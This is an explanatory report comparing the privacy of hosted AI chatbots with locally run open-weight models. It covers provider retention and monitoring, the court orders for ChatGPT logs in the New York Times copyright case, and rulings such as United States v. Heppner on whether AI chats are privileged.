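# Privacy and civil-liberties arguments for running AI models locally instead of using monitored services

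## What a provider can see, and the case for running the model yourself

Most people use AI models over the internet. When they type a prompt into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, a computer belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google generates a reply and sends it back. A model used this way is a hosted model, and the company operating it is the provider. The alternative is local inference, which means running a model on hardware the user controls, so that prompts and answers need not leave it. Local inference usually relies on an open-weight model, whose makers publish its trained parameters (the numbers that turn a prompt into a response) for anyone to download.

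An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, doesn't necessarily run locally, on the user's own hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes weights that anyone with enough hardware can run, but it also operates a chatbot on its own servers, and people who use that chatbot are still sending their prompts to a provider. Some products, such as Apple's Siri, handle what they can on the device and send harder requests to a server. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, suggests switching off the internet connection to see whether such features still work, though this is a crude test.

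Civil-liberties groups favor local inference because users' messages never reach a provider. Providers reply that someone should watch for the few users planning serious harm. Both positions depend on what a provider sees, which is easiest to show by following a single message.

### One prompt on a provider's servers

In a December 2025 post on chatbot privacy, EFF gives "how to escape an abusive relationship" as an example of a sensitive prompt. A woman might type it into ChatGPT while logged in.

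OpenAI has a fair idea of who a user is before it processes anything they write. Under its *US privacy policy* (May 2026), the company collects an account holder's name, contact details, date of birth and payment information. The user's browser also sends the time, the type of device and an IP address (the number that identifies the internet connection), from which OpenAI estimates the user's general location. Someone who uses the service without an account doesn't have to give a name, but OpenAI still receives their IP address.

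The message then reaches a data centre. Encryption protects it on the way, but the companies "still have to see your question to answer it", as The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* puts it. (Confidential computing, which uses hardware designed to stop the machine's operator from reading the data, is a recent exception.)

Software checks the message too. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching and blocklists among the company's tools. A safety classifier is a program that scores a prompt, an answer or a series of them for signs of prohibited use. Hash-matching compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal images. If none of these tools flags the message, the woman gets her answer without noticing the checks. If a classifier flags it by mistake,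 perhaps because she described her partner's violence in detail, this false positive can change what happens to the conversation afterwards.

A provider can also retain prompts and answers after it has served the request. OpenAI keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it, then in most cases removes it from its systems within 30 days. It keeps temporary chats for up to 30 days. Flagged chats can last longer. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company may keep them for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The legal scholar Theodore Christakis calculates that the text of a conversation flagged in 2026 could survive until 2028, and the scores until 2033. His study *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (2026) compares the published policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, all of which train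 on consumer chats by default.

A person may also read the exchange. Christakis found that all five providers reserve that right, though some are much more candid about it than others. Google tells Gemini users not to enter anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see", and it can keep a reviewed chat for up to three years even if the user deletes her activity. Anthropic bars its employees from accessing consumer conversations by default, but makes exceptions when a user agrees to share a chat as feedback and when designated members of its safety team need to enforce the usage policy. The woman in the example would typically have no way to find out whether anyone had selected her conversation for review.

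Finally, the provider may give the record to the police. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company gives American police the content of a chat, but a subpoena is enough for other data, such as subscriber details. Police can have the company preserve a record for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they obtain the necessary legal documents. OpenAI notifies the user before disclosure unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. In an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, it can disclose data without legal process.

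Those rules govern government requests, but providers also leave themselves room to share data unprompted. OpenAI notifies police when conversations point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and its privacy policy lets it share data if it decides, in its "sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms. Anthropic rewrote its own clause in July 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a site that compares old and new versions of company terms, the new clause lets Anthropic share data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to obey the law, prevent serious harm to people or property, address fraud or other illegal activity, or enforce its terms. The last of these is a rather broad ground for handing over a conversation, although the earlier version also mentioned enforcing contractual commitments.

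### The same prompt on a laptop

Now suppose the woman has installed a program such as Ollama or LM Studio and downloaded an open-weight model. She can turn off the Wi-Fi. The prompt goes from the keyboard into the laptop's memory, the processor computes a reply, and the reply appears on the screen.

Running the model locally removes almost every step described earlier. She needs no account, and no company receives her question or IP address. No provider's classifier can flag the question, no reviewer can open it, and there is no company log for a detective to request. If the program saves a chat history, it saves it on her own disk.

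A model run locally still has the habits its developers trained into it, because they come with the weights, but further training can change them. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes in *Open vs. Closed* (2025) how the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to remove the censorship that the Chinese government requires. Someone else could use the same freedom to train away a model's refusal to help with a crime.

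Data can still be exposed when the model runs locally on a laptop. A model that can search the web may leak data through its searches, as EFF warns, and anyone who gets hold of the laptop may be able to read what is stored on it.

### Private from whom?

Local inference protects privacy from the provider, the state and people nearby to very different degrees, but people on both sides of this debate tend to talk about privacy as if it were one thing.

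Against the provider, the protection is close to complete, since there isn't one.

Running a model locally gives only partial protection against the state. The Washington Post reviewed public records and local news in 2026 and found a dozen court cases from the previous two years that cited chatbot transcripts. In many of them, the transcripts came from searches of the users' own devices. One Missouri man agreed to let an officer look through his phone. A local model would not have helped him if his chat history was still on the phone.

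Local inference protects much better against searches that begin without a suspect. Police have used "keyword" warrants to demand that search engines identify everyone who searched for a certain phrase, and Christakis expects similar warrants for chatbot prompts. Such a warrant only works if one company holds many people's prompts.

The law on more ordinary demands is less settled than activists suggest. EFF maintains that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by American authorities, already protects chatbot conversations, but the law firm Perkins Coie calls this an open question.

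A local model can be the worse choice when the threat is someone nearby. Using one on a personal laptop does help against an employer, who may be able to read what staff type into a company account. But the woman in the example may share her laptop with the man she wants to leave, who is probably a greater threat to her than a stranger at OpenAI. A local program that saves its conversations leaves them in a folder on that laptop, while a temporary chat on a hosted service stays out of her visible history.

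### The argument for local models

The civil-liberties case runs roughly as follows.

1. People tell chatbots things they would tell almost nobody else.
2. The provider of a hosted model can read these conversations and keeps many of them.
3. Governments and litigants can demand what a provider keeps, and thieves can steal it.
4. People who know this hold back from asking.
5. Local inference removes the provider, and the provider's records with it.
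6. Lawful access to local models therefore protects people's liberty to inquire and to think.

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that chats are unusually revealing, though it predates modern chatbots. Mother Jones (2025) describes a Dutch study in which researchers at a music festival in the summer of 2019 asked nearly 300 people to confess a secret online. The researchers randomly assigned them to write to either a fairly basic chatbot or a scientist posing as a priest. Some confessed to infidelity or described sexual abuse. The two groups' confessions were equally intimate. Participants trusted the humans more but feared judgment from the chatbot less.

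The claim that people hold back looks weaker. EFF predicts that users "would be chilled" without privacy protections, and Christakis lists self-censorship among the harms of uncertainty, but neither measures it. Christakis also cites a study by Julia Ive and colleagues in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of chatbots, and people are unlikely to hold back because of risks they don't know about. He thinks uncertainty harms both users who go quiet and users who say too much because they wrongly believe the conversation is confidential.

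One could also accept the first five steps and propose a different remedy. In a December 2025 post, EFF asks AI companies to fight bulk demands in court, warn users before complying with a legal demand, and publish counts of the demands they receive. The post does not mention local models. If companies met these requests and also kept less data, perhaps few people would need to run their own model.

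Stanley's *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (2025) calls privacy a "vital advantage" of local models because people may want to search their own emails and documents without uploading them to a company, whatever that company promises by contract. Companies can also change their terms. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reported that Anthropic began training on consumer chats in September 2025 unless users opted out. EFF's guide, which its staff last reviewed in August 2026, reaches a similar but more guarded conclusion, that a local model "tends to be the most privacy protecting way to use an AI tool".

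Stanley's second argument is about power, and it would hold even if every provider kept its promises. George Orwell thought that tanks suit despots because they are expensive and hard to make, while rifles are inherently democratic. In *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley (2025) asks whether language models will be more like tanks or rifles. If a handful of companies control the models everyone uses, they can filter what people learn and refuse service to people they dislike, much as card companies today block payments to sexually oriented businesses. Running models on local hardware would remove that possibility. Open-model advocates make the same case. "Technology means power," Giada Pistilli, principal ethicist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, told MIT Technology Review in remarks reproduced by FlowingData.

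### The argument for keeping watch

The opposing case deserves the same treatment.

1. A small number of people use AI models while preparing serious harm to others.
2. Their conversations sometimes reveal this before anyone is hurt.
3. A provider that monitors conversations can block the request, close the account or alert the police.
4. If the same person runs a local model, no provider is in a position to notice.
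5. Moving from hosted to local models therefore gives up some protection, and those who lose it include potential victims who had no say in the matter.

Providers' descriptions of their own monitoring support this case most directly. OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, and tools that detect child sexual abuse material so that the company can report it. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also contacted the FBI about a Florida user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. OpenAI would not have seen those messages if he had typed them into a model running on his laptop.

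Governments do not consistently favour monitoring. They want access to provider records for investigations, but in 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, supported open models. A defence of that position in Tech Policy Press acknowledged that open models can cause real harm and proposed regulating harmful uses instead of restricting the publication of weights.

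Victims' lawyers also have reasons to be ambivalent. A record of what a chatbot user was planning may be the evidence an injured family needs, but the defendant can ask for records too. Mike Morgan, a plaintiffs' lawyer, said in a statement quoted by TechSpot that a fifteen-year-old may type things he would not tell a therapist or a parent, without realising that those messages "could end up in a defense expert's report".

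One objection to monitoring is that someone planning a serious crime can choose an unmonitored model, which leaves providers watching the careless and the innocent. How much this matters depends on how many people bother to do so. Stanley himself quotes Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging app Signal, who said that "people don't want to run their own servers". If that holds for AI, monitoring will still cover most users, including many of the dangerous ones, and local models will protect relatively few people.

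In the second part of his study, *Governments, Courts, and the Battle Over Your Chatbot Conversations*, Christakis (2026) accepts that a provider which cannot see a conversation cannot step in to prevent harm. But he finds that the criteria for reporting users to the police, the number of reports and the error rates are almost entirely hidden from the public. This makes it hard to judge how well the monitoring works. Outsiders can point to individual cases where a report led to an arrest, but they cannot work out how many innocent people providers reported.

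## The court orders over ChatGPT logs in the New York Times copyright case

A provider's retention policy states how long it intends to keep chats, but a court can overrule that policy. A court did so in 2025, in a lawsuit that did not involve the people who wrote the chats.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023. It alleged that they had copied millions of its articles to train their models, and that ChatGPT reproduces some of that material for users. Other publishers and groups of authors brought similar claims, and Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is now handling 16 of these suits together. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang oversees discovery, in which each side must give the other its relevant evidence. Chat logs are obvious evidence because they record what ChatGPT told people. In May 2024, the publishers first asked for the logs related to their articles.

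### The order to keep deleted chats

By January 2025 the publishers had learned that OpenAI was still deleting chats, and they complained to Wang. She refused to make the company preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. By May she still had no clear answer. On 13 May 2025 she ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if the user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

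OpenAI objected that it already held tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing. Wang disagreed, because the deleted chats might differ from the rest. In her second order, of 16 May 2025, she repeated a hypothetical she had put to the company in January, in which someone uses ChatGPT to get around the Times paywall, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to erase the evidence. Stein upheld her decision on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright.

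The inference is reasonable, but people also delete chats because they have written about an illness or a violent husband, and the order overrode their choice to catch a few people evading the paywall. At a hearing on 27 May, Wang tried to reassure users by repeating that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law.

OpenAI told customers in June 2025 that the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as developers who used its API. It did not cover Enterprise or Edu customers, who have more bargaining power than individual users, or developers with a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI stores nothing after processing.

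OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved on 9 October. The lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside and continue preserving data from certain listed accounts. So an American who deleted a chat in June 2025 could not count on it disappearing within 30 days, or after the order ended. In January 2026 the publishers were still asking the court to stop OpenAI from erasing the stored chats.

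### The order to hand over 20 million chats

According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample of chats given to the publishers runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise logs.

In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, and later asked the court for 120 million. The publishers eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. A sample made sense because OpenAI compresses old logs and said it could not search them without decompressing every one. In August the publishers picked their conversations from a list showing little more than dates, and OpenAI began removing names, contact details and identifying numbers.

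The publishers wanted the entire sample, but OpenAI wanted to search it and hand over only the conversations related to their work. OpenAI denies having agreed to anything more. Wang sided with the publishers in an order of 7 November 2025. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and on 24 November it also filed objections with Stein. Wang refused on 3 December, giving fuller reasons, and the next day extended the order to the authors who are also suing. MLex's *OpenAI must turn over 20m ChatGPT conversations, US magistrate judge reiterates* (2025) reports that when OpenAI asked to wait for Stein's decision, Wang replied that filing an objection does not excuse a party from complying. Stein affirmed Wang's orders in full on 5 January 2026.

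On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, of 78 million and 10 million, after working out with the plaintiffs how to de-identify them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright suits, quotes the order. Bloomberg Law reports that these logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. They are therefore presumably more useful to the publishers than the first batch. Microsoft had separately agreed to share 8.1 million logs from its Copilot assistant.

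In July 2026 the news plaintiffs asked the court to punish OpenAI. They allege that the company could search its logs all along, and that it deleted or compressed billions of conversations it should have kept searchable. They want Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* on 2 November that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could settle the main copyright questions without a trial.

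The sanctions motion shows that routine deletion, though good privacy practice, can look like destroying evidence once someone sues. A company that never stored the chats is in a much safer position than one that stores them and promises to delete them later.

### Why the privacy objection failed

The publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations contained material relevant to their claims, or between 200 and 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI used this estimate in its objection of 24 November 2025, arguing that the publishers had no reason to read the other 99.99%, which it described as private conversations between strangers and a chatbot.

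The publishers later gave a much higher figure, 14% to 24%, based on the share of chats in which people were "seeking information". OpenAI reasonably objected that this category would include someone asking how to poach an egg.

Wang had a better reason for wanting the rest of the chats, which is that they bear on OpenAI's main defense, fair use. This doctrine permits some copying without a license, and courts applying it consider, among other things, whether the copy harms the market for the original. OpenAI argues in part that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to news articles or books. Chats about unrelated subjects, such as eggs or tax returns, are evidence for that claim, and the plaintiffs are entitled to test it. OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its updated brief of 10 December 2025 that its defenses rely partly on such uses. It proposed that software sort the remaining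 chats into categories, so that the lawyers could count the uses without reading anyone's words. This was a sensible compromise, and neither judge explained in detail why they rejected it.

The federal rules require discovery to be proportional, meaning that its value to the case must justify its burden. Wang found the burden on users small because the sample was a small fraction of the tens of billions of logs, OpenAI had de-identified it, and a protective order limited who could see it. Stein could overturn her only if she had made a clear error or misapplied the law. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that Stein said OpenAI had cited no case requiring a judge to choose the least burdensome option or to explain why she had not chosen it. He upheld Wang's decision as permissible and did not have to decide whether it was the best one available.

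OpenAI relied heavily on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision about thousands of wiretapped phone calls. The appeals court held that a trial judge had gone too far by ordering their disclosure without first limiting it to the relevant ones. Stein thought chats were different because ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI (quoted in Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). That explains how OpenAI got the chats, but a user who willingly tells ChatGPT about a miscarriage has not thereby agreed to let the Times's lawyers read about it. The appeals court was concerned that strangers would read irrelevant and highly personal conversations, and it said the SEC had no right to those "even if lawfully intercepted".

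OpenAI also asked the Times for 82,150 chat logs from an internal tool that the newspaper's staff used. The Times resisted, citing the burden and the privilege that protects reporters' work, and Wang let it withhold them. Journalists have a recognized claim to protect their sources, which most ChatGPT users lack, but OpenAI reasonably complained that users who weren't part of the case got less protection than a party to it.

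The protective order restricts the logs to "attorneys' eyes only", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered To Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI says the plaintiffs can search them but can't copy or print anything unrelated to the case. The newspapers argued that their lawyers and experts had followed the confidentiality rules for two years without giving cause for concern. OpenAI replied in a letter of 14 November 2025 that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, whatever protective order was in place.

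EFF's proposed remedy is for companies to fight bulk demands in court. OpenAI did so in this case, with good lawyers and a commercial interest in winning. It got the first demand reduced from 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million, but lost on the main point before both judges. For users who want certainty that no litigant will read their chats, this remedy is a weak substitute for a local model, which leaves no company with a copy.

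### What removing names leaves behind

De-identification is supposed to make all this tolerable. It has to deal with two different problems, and it is much better at the first.

One privacy risk is that someone reading the logs might work out who wrote a chat. OpenAI's briefs cite a well-known case from August 2006, when AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users with a number in place of each name. Two Times reporters soon traced one of the numbers to a woman in Georgia, partly because she had searched for local landscapers and for people who shared her surname. The commentary *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* calls "anonymized data" a gibberish term, because a little work will connect much of almost any large dataset to real people.

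The comparison with AOL is imperfect because anyone could download the AOL file, which grouped each person's searches together, whereas the ChatGPT sample consists of separate conversations that only lawyers and experts can open. But people tell a chatbot far more in one sitting than they type into a search box. Suppose the woman from the previous section had written that her husband is a sheriff's deputy in a small county, that they have twins, and that he broke her wrist in March. Even with her name and address deleted by software, someone from that county might recognize her, though a lawyer in Manhattan almost certainly wouldn't.

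The second problem is that a chat can be private even if nobody ever learns who wrote it. OpenAI told the court in two sworn declarations that its de-identification process was not designed to remove medical details, finances, trading strategies or confidential source code, so long as they did not directly identify anyone. In a 2006 dispute over Google search queries, a federal court in California had rejected the idea that removing identifying information eliminates privacy concerns. Wang did not really engage with this. In her November order, she called the de-identification "exhaustive" and asked OpenAI to explain why it wasn't enough, although the company had raised the point before.

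OpenAI then seems to have done more than it first planned. In its November letter, it said that if it had to produce everything, it would spend another two weeks strengthening the process. By mid-December it was describing the result as intended to mask "other private information" as well. In their July 2026 motion, the publishers complained that OpenAI had redacted so much that the logs were "unusable". They have an interest in saying so, but the difficulty is real, because a chat about someone's life consists largely of details that a careful redactor would remove. The restriction on who may read the logs probably protects people who have such chats more than the redaction does.

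### Warrants, subpoenas and the third-party doctrine

The publishers got their logs through civil discovery, which is in some ways the easiest of the legal routes to a stored chat in the United States. Outside emergencies, police need a warrant before OpenAI will give them the content of a chat, which means a judge must find probable cause that it holds evidence of a crime. A subpoena for subscriber details needs no such finding. In a civil suit, nobody has to suspect the user of anything, but the evidence must be relevant and the burden of producing it proportionate.

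OpenAI asks for a warrant as a matter of policy, but it is less clear that the Constitution requires one. Under the third-party doctrine, the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect information a person has voluntarily given to a company. The Supreme Court applied this rule to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialed phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). Taken literally, the rule would also cover all prompts typed into ChatGPT.

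*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the reach of the two older cases. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records from his wireless carriers without a warrant. The Court ruled 5–4 that this was a search and that they had needed a warrant. Chief Justice Roberts's two main reasons were that the records gave a detailed picture of a person's whole life, and that people did not really choose to share them, because a phone logs its location automatically and few people can manage without one. He called the decision narrow and did not overrule the older cases.

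Chat logs fit the first reason very well, because a record of someone's questions about their marriage and health is at least as intimate as a map of their movements. They fit the second badly, because people type prompts deliberately, and Stein's remark about voluntary submission shows how easily a judge can use that against users. Email may provide a better argument for requiring a warrant. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people keep their Fourth Amendment rights in the content of messages stored with a provider, much as they do in a sealed letter at the post office. That comparison is harder to apply to prompts, because OpenAI's computers have to process a prompt to answer it, while a post office can deliver a letter without opening it.

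A win for users on this point would restrain only the government. The Fourth Amendment does not bind the Times. A federal statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, does stop many online services from giving the content of messages to private litigants, but its definitions long predate chatbots and it is uncertain how far they cover them. (Whether a user can claim legal privilege over a chat, the issue in *United States v. Heppner*, is a separate question.)

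### The exemption for Europe

The October 2025 agreement also freed OpenAI from having to keep data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, because of European law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis to hold personal data, may keep it no longer than its purpose requires, and must usually erase it when the person asks. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to hand over data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, though a company may sometimes have another lawful ground for the transfer.

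This gives Europeans stronger legal protection than American users have, but the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims. European law also did not stop Wang's original order, which expressly covered chats that privacy laws required OpenAI to delete. Europeans got their exemption nearly five months later, through negotiation.

### Which chats end up in court

The data anyone can demand from a provider depends first on what the provider has kept. According to *Le chat con le ia non sono molto riservate* (Waldvogel, 2026), an Italian translation of a Washington Post explainer, OpenAI and Anthropic both have a 30-day limit for deleted chats. OpenAI keeps chats longer, even temporary ones, when it has closed an account for breaking its rules or when the law requires it. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep chats for up to five years if the user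 allowed training on them. That year, Google deleted Gemini activity after 18 months by default and kept chats for up to 72 hours even if the user had switched history off. Some business customers can arrange for zero retention, but consumers can't.

In most of the cases that have become public, though, the provider's retention of chat logs may not have mattered much. In many of the dozen court cases in The Washington Post's August 2026 review, the transcripts came from the users, through police searches of their devices or civil discovery. In Michigan, a man's lawyer offered his client's devices as a show of openness. Less often, the AI company itself had given the conversation to the police. Twelve cases are too few to support a percentage, and TechSpot notes that the true number of such cases is probably higher because much of the evidence in investigations and lawsuits never becomes public.

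In one of the twelve, a teenager identified as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, claiming that their platforms had damaged his mental health. The companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including an October 2024 conversation in which he asked what his father had meant by saying he would get a million-dollar settlement. His lawyer says the messages did not affect the outcome. If he had used a model on his own laptop, the companies' lawyers could still have demanded the saved chats from him, and the judge could have penalized him for deleting them during the lawsuit.

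The users who wrote the 20 million chats, by contrast, weren't parties to the lawsuit, and the publishers had no reason to seek out any of them individually. Their conversations were in the sample only because OpenAI had kept them together with everyone else's. Running a model locally would have protected these users almost completely.

Government demands to OpenAI are still small by comparison. Its transparency figures show that it disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as in the same period a year earlier. Those disclosures identified the account holders, so each was probably a more serious intrusion than handing over a single de-identified chat. But people can reduce their risk of becoming suspects, whereas those in the Times sample had only used ChatGPT and kept their history.

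## United States v. Heppner: AI chats and professional confidentiality

The dispute over the ChatGPT logs was about relevance and burden. Legal privilege keeps certain confidential communications, such as those between lawyer and client, out of evidence even when they are relevant. In February 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan decided whether it covered a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude.

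### The documents in Heppner's house

Bradley Heppner was an executive at several companies, including the publicly traded GWG Holdings. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding GWG's investors of more than $150 million, partly through undisclosed deals involving companies he controlled. In 2025 he received a grand jury subpoena and learned that he was a target of the investigation. He had hired lawyers, but on his own initiative he used Claude to write reports on the charges he might face and how he might answer them. He later shared the reports with his lawyers.

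The FBI arrested Heppner in early November 2025 and searched his home under a warrant, taking papers and electronic devices. His lawyers told the prosecutors that about 31 of the seized documents recorded his exchanges with Claude, and claimed privilege over them. The prosecutors agreed not to read them until a judge had ruled. On 10 February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the government from the bench. In his written opinion a week later, *United States v. Heppner* (2026), he said he knew of no earlier case on the question. Kelly (2026) reported in *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* that Heppner was awaiting sentencing in October.

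The government got these documents from Heppner's home, so it did not need Anthropic's logs. But Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy in ruling against Heppner.

### Rakoff's reasons

Attorney-client privilege applies only if a communication is between a client and a lawyer, is confidential, and is meant to get or give legal advice. Rakoff thought the documents failed at least two of these tests and perhaps all three.

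Claude is not a lawyer, and Rakoff thought that fact alone defeated the privilege claim. Some commentators had suggested that typing into a chatbot is more like using an online word processor than talking to someone. Rakoff replied that files in a word processor aren't automatically privileged either. Quoting the legal scholar Ira Robbins, he wrote that every recognized privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", such as a client has with a licensed professional who owes duties and can face discipline.

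On confidentiality, Judge Rakoff relied heavily on Anthropic's February 2025 privacy policy. As he read it, users agreed that Anthropic could collect their prompts and Claude's answers, use them for training, and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Anthropic could also disclose personal data in connection with a dispute, even without a subpoena. Rakoff concluded that Heppner therefore had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. He also cited Judge Stein's remark that ChatGPT users had disclosed their chats voluntarily. Stein had been discussing de-identified logs, about six weeks before Rakoff cited the remark in rejecting a named defendant's claim of privilege.

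Rakoff found it enough to consider what Anthropic was entitled to do with Heppner's chats. He did not ask whether the company had trained on them or whether any employee had looked at them.

In a footnote, Rakoff applied the same reasoning with more serious consequences. Heppner's lawyers said that some of his prompts contained things they had told him. Rakoff wrote that even if that information was originally privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, just as if he had told any other outsider.

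Rakoff found the purpose of the chats a closer question. The lawyers said Heppner had used Claude for the "express purpose of talking to counsel", but conceded that they hadn't directed him to. If they had, Rakoff suggested, Claude might arguably have counted as something like a lawyer's agent. (Under *Kovel*, a 1961 case, privilege can extend to an accountant or other specialist who helps a lawyer advise a client.) Since Heppner acted alone, the question became whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which Claude disclaims giving. When prosecutors asked, its reply was that it wasn't a lawyer and that the user should consult one. Heppner later gave the documents to his lawyers, but that didn't help, because ordinary documents are not "alchemically changed into privileged ones" in that way.

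Heppner's fallback argument relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff read the doctrine as protecting lawyers' thinking. Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents, and they admitted that the documents later affected their strategy but did not reflect it when he created them. Rakoff declined to follow a 2021 decision by a magistrate judge in the same district, which had protected a litigant's own preparations without requiring that a lawyer direct them.

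Heppner also cited a rule of criminal procedure that lets a defendant withhold documents he made for his own defense when the government requests them in pretrial discovery. Rakoff held that the rule did not apply because the FBI had seized the documents under a warrant. If prosecutors had needed to request them, Heppner might have been able to refuse.

### Warner v. Gilbarco and later rulings

On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026). Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco, a maker of gas station equipment, without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti refused the demand. The federal rule on work product in civil cases covers documents prepared for litigation by a "party or its representative", so a litigant doesn't need a lawyer to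 benefit from it.

Gilbarco replied that Warner had waived this protection by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that a client can lose attorney-client privilege by telling almost any outsider, but a litigant loses work product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. He added that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background.

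*Warner* is not especially strong authority. Gilbarco filed its request 18 days after discovery closed, and Patti also rejected it as late and irrelevant. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that Patti did not address attorney-client privilege, though the firm was also surprised that Rakoff denied Heppner work product protection.

Later courts have mostly sided with Patti where the user had no lawyer. Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell gave the fullest reasoning in March 2026, in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), an employment case in Colorado. She distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case and Heppner had acted apart from his lawyer, whereas someone without a lawyer is both party and advocate. She also disagreed that a provider's access ends all privacy. By that logic, she suggested, everyone with a Gmail account would have given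 up confidentiality. She thought chatbot users arguably have a better claim than email users, because chatbots simulate empathy and invite people to confide in them.

A federal court in New Mexico adopted her reasoning in April, according to Charlotin's database of such rulings. A New York trial court did the same in June in *Assini v Hayward* (2026). John Recchio was a defendant without a lawyer, and his opponents had subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts he had used to draft his filings, along with every prompt that mentioned the opponents or the dispute. Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed the subpoena but warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation. New England Biz Law Update (2026) counts this among a string of cases on self-represented litigants that had the same outcome.

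The Texas Business Court went further on 3 June 2026, when it protected a company executive's ChatGPT conversations in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. Companies generally have to appear through a lawyer, so the special needs of people without one are unlikely to explain this result. The law firm Ogletree reports that Judge Dorfman expressly disagreed with *Heppner*, but he also noted that the Texas rules set a different standard for work product. According to Haynes Boone's *Texas Business Court* (2026), a party claiming this protection takes on real transparency obligations.

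These rulings protect what a litigant was thinking, but not necessarily the fact that she used AI. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* makes the same distinction. Archie Morgan, the plaintiff in the Colorado case, had to name any AI tool he had used with his former employer's confidential documents.

Expert witnesses get much less protection, because the other side is entitled to examine their methods. In May 2026 a Connecticut court ordered an environmental group suing Shell to disclose any prompts that its expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, had used, or to certify, after a diligent search, that there were none. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a ruling that the prompts an expert's team used to choose her documents are part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept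 a complete record of those prompts.

### Should a privacy policy decide the question?

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, published on the legal site Lawfare, that Rakoff reached the right result but should have based it only on the facts that Claude isn't a lawyer and that no lawyer had directed Heppner to use it.

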